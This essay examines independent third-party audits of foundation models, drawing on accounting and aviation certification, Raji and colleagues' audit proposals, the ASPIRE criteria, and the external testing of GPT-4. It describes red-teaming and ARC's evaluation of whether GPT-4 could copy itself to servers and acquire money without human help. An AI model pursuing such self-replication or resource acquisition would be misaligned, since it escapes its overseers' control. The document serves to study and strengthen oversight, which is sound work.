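# Designing an independent third-party audit system for foundation models

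## Third-party audits, and what outsiders could do in 2022

A third-party audit of an AI model is a check on the model, or on the company that built it, by someone independent of that company. Accountants who audit listed firms and inspectors who approve aircraft have done comparable work for decades. AI auditing was still new in 2022. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out that people had used the word "audit" for many different kinds of evaluation, so a few terms need defining first.

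A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, which its developer or other companies then adapt to many uses, such as chatbots and coding assistants. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues coined the term, according to *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text by predicting a likely continuation of what the user typed. The most capable foundation models are called frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the best. Unlike a tool that screens job applicants, a foundation model has no single task for which someone can write down what it should do, and its developer may know little about where other companies will use it.

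*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of how something performs with how people expect it to behave. An audit therefore needs a stated expectation, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An evaluation needs neither, because *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any empirical assessment of a model's properties. Red-teaming is an organised attempt to find flaws by thinking and acting like an attacker.

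Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will not help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. An evaluator asks the chatbot several hundred questions about pathogens and counts the useful answers. A red team spends a week trying to trick it into helping. An auditor starts with the company's claim, reviews both sets of results and how the company got them, perhaps runs more tests, and reports whether the evidence supports the claim.

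Audits are conventionally divided into three types, depending on who does them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier or hires somebody to do so. For example, a city might have face-recognition software tested for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party does the checking, usually against standards fixed in advance. Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal oversight, by people the audited company employs or contracts, from external oversight, by people with no such tie.

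The two divisions differ on how to classify a consultant whom a company hires to audit it. One example of a third-party audit that Raji and colleagues give is the work of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the EU, would class this as a second-party audit. It defines a third party as someone with no contract with the developer, which also excludes the big accountancy firms that sell AI audits as a service. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call the hired consultant a third party but deny that the work is external oversight, because of who pays for it.

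Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one when the company picks the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation of a single assessment but did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue let people read the results only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

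Yet a flat rule against contracts would exclude the most familiar third-party audit, the financial audit. A listed company chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and Raji and colleagues still class that audit as third-party. Outside rules keep the accountants at some distance from their client. No comparable rules bound a hired AI auditor in 2022, so for AI the safer default is the narrow definition, in which a third-party auditor is neither the company nor its contractual partner.

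### How an audit runs in accounting and in aviation

At the end of each financial year, the managers of a listed American company prepare its financial statements, including the balance sheet, income statement and statement of cash flows. They follow an accounting framework, normally the US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, which determines, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor judges the statements against this framework. Separate rules govern the auditor's own conduct. For listed companies, these rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

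The auditor is an accounting firm registered with the PCAOB, and US securities law requires it to be independent of the client. It can see records that the public cannot, such as ledgers, contracts and invoices. Since it cannot read everything, it first works out where the financial statements are most likely to be wrong, through error or fraud, and focuses its tests there. If the company booked an unusual share of its sales in the last days of December, the auditor might take a sample of those sales and match each one with shipping papers and a payment. The PCAOB calls this examining evidence "on a test basis". The auditor also evaluates management's choice of accounting principles and its large estimates, such as how many customers will never pay.

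The auditor then gives an opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a clean or "unqualified" opinion means that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the framework. "Material" means, roughly, large enough to sway an investor. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has three alternatives under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. It can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the statements except for the effects of a named matter, give an adverse opinion, which rejects them, or state that it can give no opinion. Even in a clean report, the auditor must usually identify the matters that required the hardest judgement, explain how it dealt with them, and give the year it began auditing the company.

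The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board. The report exists because most of its readers will never see the company's invoices. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal, companies know more than their investors, and an independent opinion reduces that gap. The auditor keeps most of what it saw confidential. The PCAOB does not expect it to reveal facts that the company has not published, unless it needs them to explain one of those hard judgements.

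Safety certification works differently, because a public authority does the checking and nobody may use the product until it approves. For aircraft designed in the EU that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the approval is a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of one design. EASA's *From idea to the sky* follows an invented manufacturer, SuperFlying, through four stages:

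1. SuperFlying presents its design, and EASA fixes the certification basis, the set of rules that this aircraft has to meet.
2. The two agree on how SuperFlying will prove that it meets each rule.
3. SuperFlying supplies the proof, by analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. EASA's experts read documents and witness tests, and they look harder where the risk is greater, as EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains.
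4. If the proof satisfies EASA, it issues the certificate.

Certifying a large airliner usually takes five to seven years. The US regulator, the FAA, puts the time at five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended one. EASA approves the design organisation's procedures, staff and resources separately from the aircraft. After certification, the manufacturer must report any occurrence that could make the aircraft unsafe and propose a correction, which EASA must validate.

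Airbus wanted to build an extra fuel tank into the fuselage of the A321XLR, but the existing rules for large aeroplanes did not fully cover such a tank. EASA wrote special conditions for it on crash safety, fire and the protection of the people on board. Before the aircraft was certified, Airbus and EASA held over 400 technical meetings, flew 900 test hours on three aircraft and worked through more than 500 documents. An unfamiliar design can therefore be certified if an authority has the expertise to write the missing rules. In 2022, foundation models had no such authority and no equivalent of the accounting framework. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already acknowledged that nobody had established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems.

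### What developers know and outsiders do not

The company that trains a model knows what data it used, which tests it ran before release, what the results were and which tests it skipped. Outsiders in 2022 had far less information. Mökander and colleagues note that some large language models were available only through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a prompt and returns an answer, and that companies did not release others at all. Researchers can use an API to ask a model questions and tally its answers, but not to read the training data or find out what the company's own testers saw.

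Some reasons for secrecy are good. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists protecting commercial secrets and personal data, and withholding details that could help someone misuse the system. But a company that simply wants to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons, and the two cases look alike from outside.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, treat good governance as partly an information problem, and they describe two ways a developer's own account can fail. The developer may misrepresent what it knows. They compare this to the tobacco industry, which for about fifty years concealed its data on the harm its products did. Or the developer may "put blinders on" and avoid finding out. An enforced duty to publish test results would deal with concealment, but a developer could still avoid finding out by not running the tests. Even a well-intentioned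 developer will miss important flaws, because a model has so many possible behaviours and uses.

The tobacco case shows that an industry can hide what it knows for decades, but it isn't evidence that any AI company has done so. Anderljung and colleagues claim only that AI developers will face similar incentives. The case also doesn't show that outsiders make better testers. Shevlane and colleagues argue that nothing can replace a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers know the design and have deeper access than an API gives. Mökander and colleagues write that internal auditors can see inside the company but risk colluding with it, while external auditors are freer to speak but often see too little.

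An auditor with confidential access is supposed to get around this problem. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an arrangement in which the auditor sees restricted information, then either vouches for the company's claims or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form, much as accountants do for investors. The arrangement requires someone to give the auditor access, and in AI that was nearly always the company.

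Outsiders achieved a good deal without permission, mostly on systems narrower than foundation models. NIST, the US standards institute, tested face-recognition software regularly for years but began measuring demographic differences only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to them. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues, who describe this case, also report that outside audits carried legal risks. New York University researchers who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist demand, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats from Instagram.

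Access has improved since then, but Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier systems still had only the same access as an ordinary user.

### From verifiable claims to external scrutiny, 2020 to 2023

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* examined how AI companies could make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can weigh against evidence. Until then, companies had mainly offered principles. Miles Brundage led the report, which grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. It left open who should conduct audits and who should pay for them, and the first of its ten recommendations was to create a task force to research both questions.

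In June 2022, Raji and colleagues examined auditing as an institution, including who selects auditors, what they may see and who oversees them. Theirs was the first proposal in this series to do so at length. It covers deployed algorithms in general, mainly in the United States, in fields such as hiring, tenant screening and child welfare, and hardly mentions language models.

Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and the later proposals are about language models. In February 2023 Mökander and colleagues published a procedure for auditing these models at three levels, from the company down to the finished application, but explicitly did not address who should do the auditing. Because the later proposals have a different subject, they are harder to combine with the earlier ones than the shared vocabulary suggests. Inspectors of nursing homes or company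 accounts have a standard to check against, but Mökander and colleagues doubted that checking compliance could be enough for language models, because the standards had yet to emerge.

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published "Model evaluation for extreme risks" in May 2023. The paper is about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone obtain weapons. They gave external auditors a role in this testing and said the supply of such auditors was underdeveloped.

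In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to internal and external red-teaming that draws on independent experts, to rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and to public reports on what their models can and cannot safely do. It covers only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies, among them IBM and Nvidia, joined in September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). None of the commitments calls for an audit, so a company could meet them by choosing its own experts, setting the terms of their work, and reporting the results itself.

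In November 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published criteria for "external scrutiny", their term for auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and other research by anyone the developer does not employ. It includes work by journalists and academics that, according to Raji and colleagues, people do not conventionally count as auditing. It also includes work by consultants the developer hires, since contractors are not employees. Anderljung and colleagues address this under a separate criterion, independence, which depends on how much control the developer gives up.

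## The 2022 proposal to put auditor independence first

Most of the laws and bills that called for algorithmic audits in 2022 left the work to the companies. Raji and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill in the US Congress) and several state and city proposals. They thought this ignored the people with the best record, the journalists, academics and campaign groups who had uncovered some of the worst algorithmic failures from outside. Those groups' work had led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls.

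Raji, a computer scientist, had sketched an alternative in October 2021, which Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes. It combined a national system for reporting algorithmic harm, an independent board to certify and oversee auditors, and a legal right for certified auditors to get data through a regulator. She wrote the 2022 paper, "Outsider Oversight", with Peggy Xu and two Stanford law professors, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho. The paper adds evidence from industries with decades of auditing.

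### Five objections to the audit policy of the time

The rules described what an internal audit should contain, on the assumption that insiders would carry it out. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, specified the contents of a "bias audit", and Britain's data-protection regulator described the graphs and calculations it expected to see.

Insiders also tend to check what worries the company, its customers and its regulators. A firm that sells policing software listens to the police who buy it, while residents of the areas they patrol may want something different. Internal teams can also come to focus on whatever is easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter and Facebook of concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy and misinformation.

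The third objection is conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

When lawmakers did want outsiders involved, they allowed very few. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, reserved outside access for academic researchers. American bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which lacked the staff for the work. One bill would have given it 75 more positions.

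Raji and colleagues blame this shortage of capacity for audits that had already failed. They cite NIST's late start on examining demographic differences in face recognition, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reliance largely on benchmarks from the companies that made AI medical devices. These cases show that internal checks and understaffed regulators can fail, but they don't show how often this happens.

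Raji and colleagues saw a cautionary example in ESG, the environmental, social and governance reporting that many investors now ask for, although some supporters of internal audits had pointed to its success. ESG covers topics ranging from global warming to executive pay, so a company can obtain a certificate without anyone being sure which standards it has met.

### Thirteen audit schemes compared

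Raji and colleagues break the design of an audit system into five dimensions. Target and scope cover how the system picks companies to audit and what question the auditor must answer. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether auditors must rotate between clients. Auditor privileges include access to premises and records, and protection against lawsuits or retaliation. Professional standards set the auditor's methods and qualifications. Post-audit actions are the required responses to the findings, such as publishing them or fixing the fault.

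They then classify 13 existing schemes, most run by American agencies. The table gives their main entries. The "auditee" is the company under audit, and "accreditation" means that an official or professional body has recognized the auditor as competent.

| Scheme | Party | What starts an audit | Who chooses and pays | Auditor | Accreditation | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software quality | First | Company's choice | Auditee | Private | No | No |
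| Environmental self-audits | First | Company's choice | Auditee | Private | No | Yes |
| Confectionery suppliers | Second | Company's choice | Auditee | Private | No | No |
| Telecoms products on sale | Third | Random sample | Auditee | Private | Yes | No |
| Medical devices | Third | Risk | Auditee | Private | Yes | No |
| Children's products | Third | Covers everyone | Auditee | Private | Yes | No |
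| Organic labels | Third | Covers everyone | Auditee | Private | Yes | No |
| Listed-company accounts | Third | Covers everyone | Auditee | Private | Yes | No |
| California greenhouse-gas reports | Third | Covers everyone | Auditee | Private | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation whistleblowing | Third | Complaint | Regulator | Public | No | No |
| Clinical trials | Third | Complaint | Regulator | Public | No | No |
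| Drugs on sale | Third | Risk or complaint | Regulator | Public | No | Yes |
| Nursing homes | Third | Covers everyone | Regulator | Public | No | Yes |

Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, and they must be audited every year. The partner who leads the audit must rotate, but the firm may stay. The auditor can read the company's records, visit its sites, examine its governance and recommend changes. To be accredited, the firm must register with the PCAOB. By registering, a firm agrees to follow the board's standards and submit to its inspections (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*).

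The "no" under public results is odd, because Raji and colleagues themselves point out that anyone can look up a listed company's audit report in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB must also by law report publicly on each inspection of an audit firm, and it issues more than 150 such reports a year. The same article discusses whether the board's new leadership is softening its findings on the largest firms.

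A nursing home has much less say over its inspections. To take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health-insurance programmes, it must admit state inspectors whom it neither chooses nor pays. They come about once a year, and more often after complaints or poor performance, according to Medicare's *Health inspections for nursing homes*. They conduct interviews, read clinical records and watch how staff treat residents. The scheme has no rotation or accreditation requirement, presumably because the inspectors work for the state. But federal inspectors sometimes check their work by inspecting a home again within 60 days and comparing the results, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*.

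State inspectors are independent of the nursing homes they inspect and can call for corrections. The federal government publishes their findings on a website called Care Compare, but the published record has not been reliable. In *CMS Did Not Accurately Report on Care Compare One or More Deficiencies*, the US health department's inspector general estimated from a random sample of 100 of 15,377 homes that the website had at least one deficiency wrong for two-thirds of homes.

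Raji and colleagues find several patterns in the table. Nearly every scheme has specific standards that limit what the auditor must decide. An organic inspector, for instance, checks a farm against a federal standard and doesn't have to judge whether its farming is good. Every scheme also gives the auditor some access to confidential information. This is probably their best evidence against the claim that trade secrets rule out serious AI audits, since drug companies and banks have secrets too.

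In six of the ten third-party schemes, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor, and all six require accreditation. Public officials conduct the audits in the other four. In three of those, they act on complaints or signs of risk, and Raji and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Only two schemes require auditor rotation. Auditors can recommend or require changes in 12 of the 13 schemes, but the table records a duty to publish in only four.

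### When the auditee controls the audit

Because third-party audits differ so much, Raji and colleagues do not treat the label as a sign of quality. They argue that such an audit may amount to a self-audit when the auditee chooses and pays the auditor and decides the scope and access, and when little has to happen afterwards.

Suppose a company that sells tenant-screening software to landlords hires an auditor it knows to be lenient. It asks for a review of one product and supplies documents but no data. If the report is still unfavorable, the company doesn't publish it. At every stage, how much the audit reveals depends on how much bad news the company is willing to hear. A self-audit has the same weakness. A more honest auditor would not solve the problem, because the company could choose not to hire that auditor, keep the auditor away from the fault, or keep the report from the public.

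The three conditions have to be considered together. Audits of company accounts meet the first, but accounting and auditing standards determine much of their scope, the auditor sees confidential records, and investors receive the auditor's opinion. So the argument does not imply that every audit a company pays for is worthless, although Raji and colleagues would still prefer someone else to pay. Nursing-home inspections meet none of the conditions.

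Auditors of frontier AI still have limited independence from developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers could still "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that used non-public information. In December 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six AI companies had each promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promises are voluntary, leave the hiring to the companies, and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

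### What Raji and colleagues recommend

Their recommendations cover all five dimensions:

- A national incident-reporting system would let outsiders report harm from algorithms. Regulators would use the reports to decide whom to audit first, and could pay outsiders to examine systems that people keep reporting. Nobody can complain about an algorithm they have never heard of, so the public would also need to know which ones are in use. Some communities complain less than others, and the system would have to seek out their reports.
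- An audit oversight board, on the model of the PCAOB, would monitor auditors and settle the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline them, require rotation and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. It could sit inside a public agency or stand alone.
- A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay, so that the auditor did not depend on the auditee for work.
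- Auditors would get mediated access, meaning that they could test a system without the company handing it over. NIST already did this for face recognition by having companies run their models through a special interface. The board might vet the auditors first.
- Auditors would have training, common standards and accreditation. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to licensing, a government permit to do the work, because licensing tends to reduce supply and they expected demand to grow. Journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could qualify. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor could lose its credentials, and professional standards would help decide when auditors deserve legal immunity.
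- A registry would hold a report of every audit, with summaries open to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. Companies could no longer use a non-disclosure agreement to bury the findings.
- Auditors would return, including after a product's release. Repeated outside audits had revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

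Under these recommendations, an audit in the tenant-screening case might begin when renters in several cities report that the software has confused them with other people, and a regulator notices the cluster. The regulator would assign an accredited auditor, pay from the central fund, and have the auditor answer a narrow question. Raji and colleagues say that "Is there bias?" is too vague, and suggest asking whether a product breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. The auditor would test the software through a controlled interface and file a report with a summary that landlords and renters can read. A year later, someone would check whether the company had fixed the fault.

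Each of these parts has a precedent except the one most important to the argument, which is payment of private auditors by someone other than the auditee. None of the 13 existing schemes surveyed does this. Where the regulator chooses and pays the auditors, they are public officials. The case for a central fund therefore rests on separate studies, mainly a randomised trial of environmental auditors in India.

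Raji, Honigsberg and Ho also co-wrote the 2024 article by Guha and colleagues. It still recommends pooled payment and a PCAOB-style board, though it calls the PCAOB "an imperfect model". It describes the main alternative, audits by the government itself, as unrealistic without large changes in the AI workforce, because agencies have too few experts for the number of systems they might have to examine.

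### Limits that Raji and colleagues acknowledge

Raji and colleagues call their evidence "selective and incomplete". It comes from fields as far apart as restaurant hygiene and credit ratings, and their analysis mainly covers the United States. They also count public inspections as audits because, they argue, both look for the same faults, though some readers might dispute that classification. They don't want companies to stop auditing themselves, but they object to relying on internal audits alone.

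The 2022 proposal also concedes that the features may interact. Access, for example, may help only if the auditor is independent. This point deserves more prominence than a place in a short section on limitations, because the central argument is about what happens when three features are missing together. The cited studies mostly examine one feature at a time, such as who pays or how much training auditors have, and none tests that combination. The argument is a plausible inference from their separate results.

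The 2022 proposal deliberately takes no position on whether legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation should bring the changes about. An industry could set up an accreditation body by itself, but companies seem much less likely to volunteer for a registry that overrides their non-disclosure agreements, or for an auditor they did not choose. In 2021 Raji suggested the FTC as the body to make the changes. She thought it could act within a couple of years because it already had legal powers to obtain information, an incident database and a way of vetting auditors. By 2024, Guha and colleagues had concluded that the FTC lacked the technical and institutional capacity for a full auditing programme.

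### What changes for a general-purpose model

The proposal fits tenant screening well because the software has one purpose and the people it harms are fairly easy to find. A foundation model, however, may be used in hundreds of products, and someone harmed by one of them may not know which model it uses. Relying on complaints also works poorly for rare disasters, because the first report of a model helping to build a weapon could come too late. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could audit all of them without needing complaints to choose between them.

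The scope of an audit is harder to settle. Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can sensibly audit a large platform algorithm by algorithm, and they advise limiting audits to particular uses or self-contained systems. For a foundation model, this would mean auditing, for example, a recruitment tool built on it but not the model itself. Brundage and colleagues would instead audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Their auditors would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own safety policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice.

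An audit on that scale needs more than an interface like NIST's, which lets an auditor test a model but not see how the company built it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues distrust non-disclosure agreements that hide an audit's findings, but this one would protect the evidence and need not stop the auditor from publishing a conclusion.

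Standards are likely to come slowly. New York City twice delayed enforcing its audit law for hiring software, a much narrower subject, after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Guha and colleagues also note that NIST and the FBI began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but a standard on fingerprint ridges appeared only in 1986. A foundation model would be obsolete long before a 19-year process finished.

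Models also change after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that it expire once its main assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of the rest. Guha and colleagues worry that a new audit after every update would be unwieldy and could discourage companies from making urgent fixes. These positions are compatible if minor updates do not trigger a full review, but someone independent of the developer would have to decide which updates are minor.

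The recommendations on independence need the least adaptation. Brundage and colleagues also want a PCAOB-style body to oversee auditors. They add disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They are more tentative than Raji and colleagues about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

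## The ASPIRE criteria for frontier language models

An auditor can check tenant-screening software against the Fair Housing Act, but in November 2023 there was no comparable set of rules for frontier language models. In a short workshop paper, Anderljung and colleagues therefore asked what outsiders would need to learn anything reliable about such a model. Most of the ten researchers were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper lists six requirements, abbreviated as ASPIRE: Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality, Independence, Resources and Expertise.

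"Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs" proposes that outsiders report on a model's capabilities, controllability and impacts. Capabilities are what the model can do, including what it could help a criminal do, and knowing them helps people decide which uses are appropriate. Controllability is how reliably the model does what its users and developer intend, which affects how often it causes harm by accident. Impacts are the model's effects on the world, such as lost jobs or more disinformation, and these may justify new safeguards or even a recall.

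Outsiders can check a developer's claims, but their scrutiny is useful even when developers are honest, because they also bring knowledge and motives that an internal safety team lacks. Customers, campaigners and legislators all need the outsiders' findings. Anderljung and colleagues call good information "close to a necessary condition" for governing AI well, though not a sufficient one. It is hard to imagine a society keeping its medicines or aircraft safe without such information.

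Bad scrutiny could be worse than none if it makes people feel safe when they are not. The paper uses Enron's auditors as a cautionary example. Each of the six ASPIRE criteria is meant to prevent a particular way that scrutiny can fail.

### The six requirements

Access is the first criterion because outsiders can't test a model without it. Anderljung and colleagues argue that these external "scrutinisers" need to query the model many times, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and study versions without safety training. They also need background information on how the developer built it. An appendix lists nine kinds of access in all. Without this access, a tester may see a model refuse a request and wrongly conclude that it is incapable of the task. However, each additional person with access increases the risk that the model or the methods behind it will leak, and nobody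 can reverse a leak. As a compromise, Anderljung and colleagues propose structured access through a controlled cloud interface, much like the mediated access that Raji and colleagues recommend. Anderljung and colleagues advise policymakers to mandate secure access for scrutinisers who qualify through accreditation or vetting, and to support a dedicated research interface that a third party could run.

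A searching attitude corrects for reliance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scored answers. Benchmarks are easy to standardise, but they go out of date as models improve, and a company can design its product to pass them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. In 2023, people were still developing benchmarks for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Scrutinisers should try to "break" a model, by getting it to do something undesirable, and to "stretch" it, by finding the most it can do. A tester who fears a lawsuit over an honest mistake will probably stick to a checklist, so the first recommendation here is a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing in good faith. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest having several independent teams test the same model and rewarding those that expose flaws. Standards should name the dangerous abilities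 to look for and let testers choose their methods.

Proportionality means more scrutiny for a model that is more capable, more novel in design, easier to misuse, or intended for a sensitive field or a very large public. Without it, auditors could spend time on a minor variant when a far more dangerous model needed their attention. Because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been tested, Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators begin with a prediction based on earlier models, then raise or lower scrutiny as results come in. They suggest a classification like biosafety levels, which determine the precautions a laboratory must take with different germs.

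For Independence they adopt, and credit, the argument of Raji and colleagues about companies that control their own audits. The developer must give up some control over four decisions:

- Selection and compensation: who examines the model, and on what pay. A developer that controls this can encourage friendly treatment.
- Scope and methods: which questions the scrutinisers ask and how they go about answering them. Otherwise the developer can put the important questions off-limits.
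- Access: who gets how much. Whoever decides this has a veto over the work.
- Post-scrutiny actions: who receives the results, and in what form. A developer that can silence its scrutinisers can keep the findings from anyone who might act on them.

Anderljung and colleagues' recommendations are less demanding than this list. They recommend that policymakers develop standards of independence covering the four decisions, promote standard contracts, stop companies from imposing unreasonable non-disclosure agreements, and set up oversight of the scrutinisers, including rules on conflicts of interest. The paper does not specify how much control counts as "some".

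The resources criterion covers time, money and computing power. The ASPIRE paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a rushed approval and recommends at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before release, with more time as the risks grow. Developers should provide enough money and computing power, and pay should be high enough to attract leading experts.

Expertise has to be broad and deep. No single team knows enough about law, medicine, computer security and the world's languages to examine a general-purpose model, and a narrow group will overlook harms to people unlike its members. Some knowledge is also scarce, since perhaps only a few government bodies employ specialists who can judge whether a model helps with a biological weapon. The paper therefore recommends public funding to train evaluators outside the companies, and using government experts for questions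 of national security.

### Scientists more than auditors

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that scrutinisers "might be better understood as scientists rather than auditors". An auditor compares a system with best practice, whereas a scientist can discover something, such as an ability nobody had predicted, without starting from a standard.

The comparison with scientists fits only one of the two jobs the paper gives scrutinisers, which is looking for unknown abilities. The other job is auditing in the ordinary sense, which includes verifying a developer's claims and checking whether it has kept its public commitments. The two jobs need different safeguards. Other scientists can repeat an experiment if they have the same model, but hardly anyone can repeat a confidential inspection, so people who read its findings have to trust the inspector. This is presumably why the paper recommends accreditation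 and conflict-of-interest rules even though it prefers scientists.

The paper's account of a model's life includes both kinds of work. During development, outsiders could predict what a planned model will be able to do by studying smaller models of the same design or inspecting the training data. They could then test the model at intervals during training and compare the results with the developer's responsible scaling policy, a published statement of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. Testing this early can make faults cheaper to fix and show that a model needs better protection against theft before it is finished.

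Before release, scrutinisers would red-team the model and its safeguards. Their results would inform the release decision and the warnings given to companies that build on the model.

Scrutiny would continue after release because users keep finding abilities that testers missed, often by writing a better prompt or connecting the model to other software. If the developer still runs the model on its own servers, it can respond by tightening the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded.

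### Grading the outside testing of GPT-4

The criteria are easier to judge on a real case, such as GPT-4. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and it is long obsolete, but several of its outside testers have publicly described their work. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, states that the company began recruiting experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. They included a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help. That team later became METR, an independent evaluation group.

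ARC had only partial access. It received several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and it never received the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The system card acknowledges that to judge the released model reliably, ARC would have to test that model and do its own fine-tuning. However, the experts could use an early version with very few safeguards, which is close to what the ASPIRE appendix calls for.

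ARC's team showed a searching attitude when it tested GPT-4. Beth Barnes, who led the team, described its method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023. The team gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server with a copy of itself, and watched where it failed. Then they asked whether slightly better tools would have got it past that point, supplied the tools and tried again. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a person carried out its browsing instructions. Sometimes a tester picked the most promising of several outputs or corrected an invented fact. This help was a substitute for fine-tuning. If the model still failed with it, the failure was better evidence of a real limit.

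Other testers did less well. Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur on the red team, wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that most participants had little skill in prompting and that OpenAI offered them little coaching or feedback. He thought many underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. For searching attitude, ARC deserves a good mark and the exercise as a whole perhaps a middling one.

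Proportionality is hard to grade because no scheme linked a level of risk to an amount of testing. OpenAI began with the areas it thought most dangerous and adjusted as it went, which is in the spirit of the criterion. But when Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model, the company told him it could not comment.

The testing fails the Independence criterion. OpenAI selected the experts, chose the risk areas and decided which versions they could use. On the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes recalled that OpenAI also approached ARC. ARC designed its own tasks, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to ask permission before publishing. METR has since written that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4. It had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation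 that its results would affect the release.

Barnes also had ties to OpenAI. She told AXRP that she had left in summer 2022, had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and had sold her shares by the end of 2023. She had not understood the agreement to forbid true statements about a model's problems, and said that confidentiality limited her far more. The kind of conflict-of-interest rule that Anderljung and colleagues recommend would at least have required her to disclose these ties at the time, though they do not suggest that ARC's findings were wrong.

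Labenz's experience bears on the fourth decision, what happens to the findings. By his own account, he worried that OpenAI could not control the model, though he had told the company that he supported the launch. He consulted friends in AI safety and then a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. He says OpenAI then ended his access and removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company, even though he had taken his concerns to the board, which is legally responsible for overseeing OpenAI.

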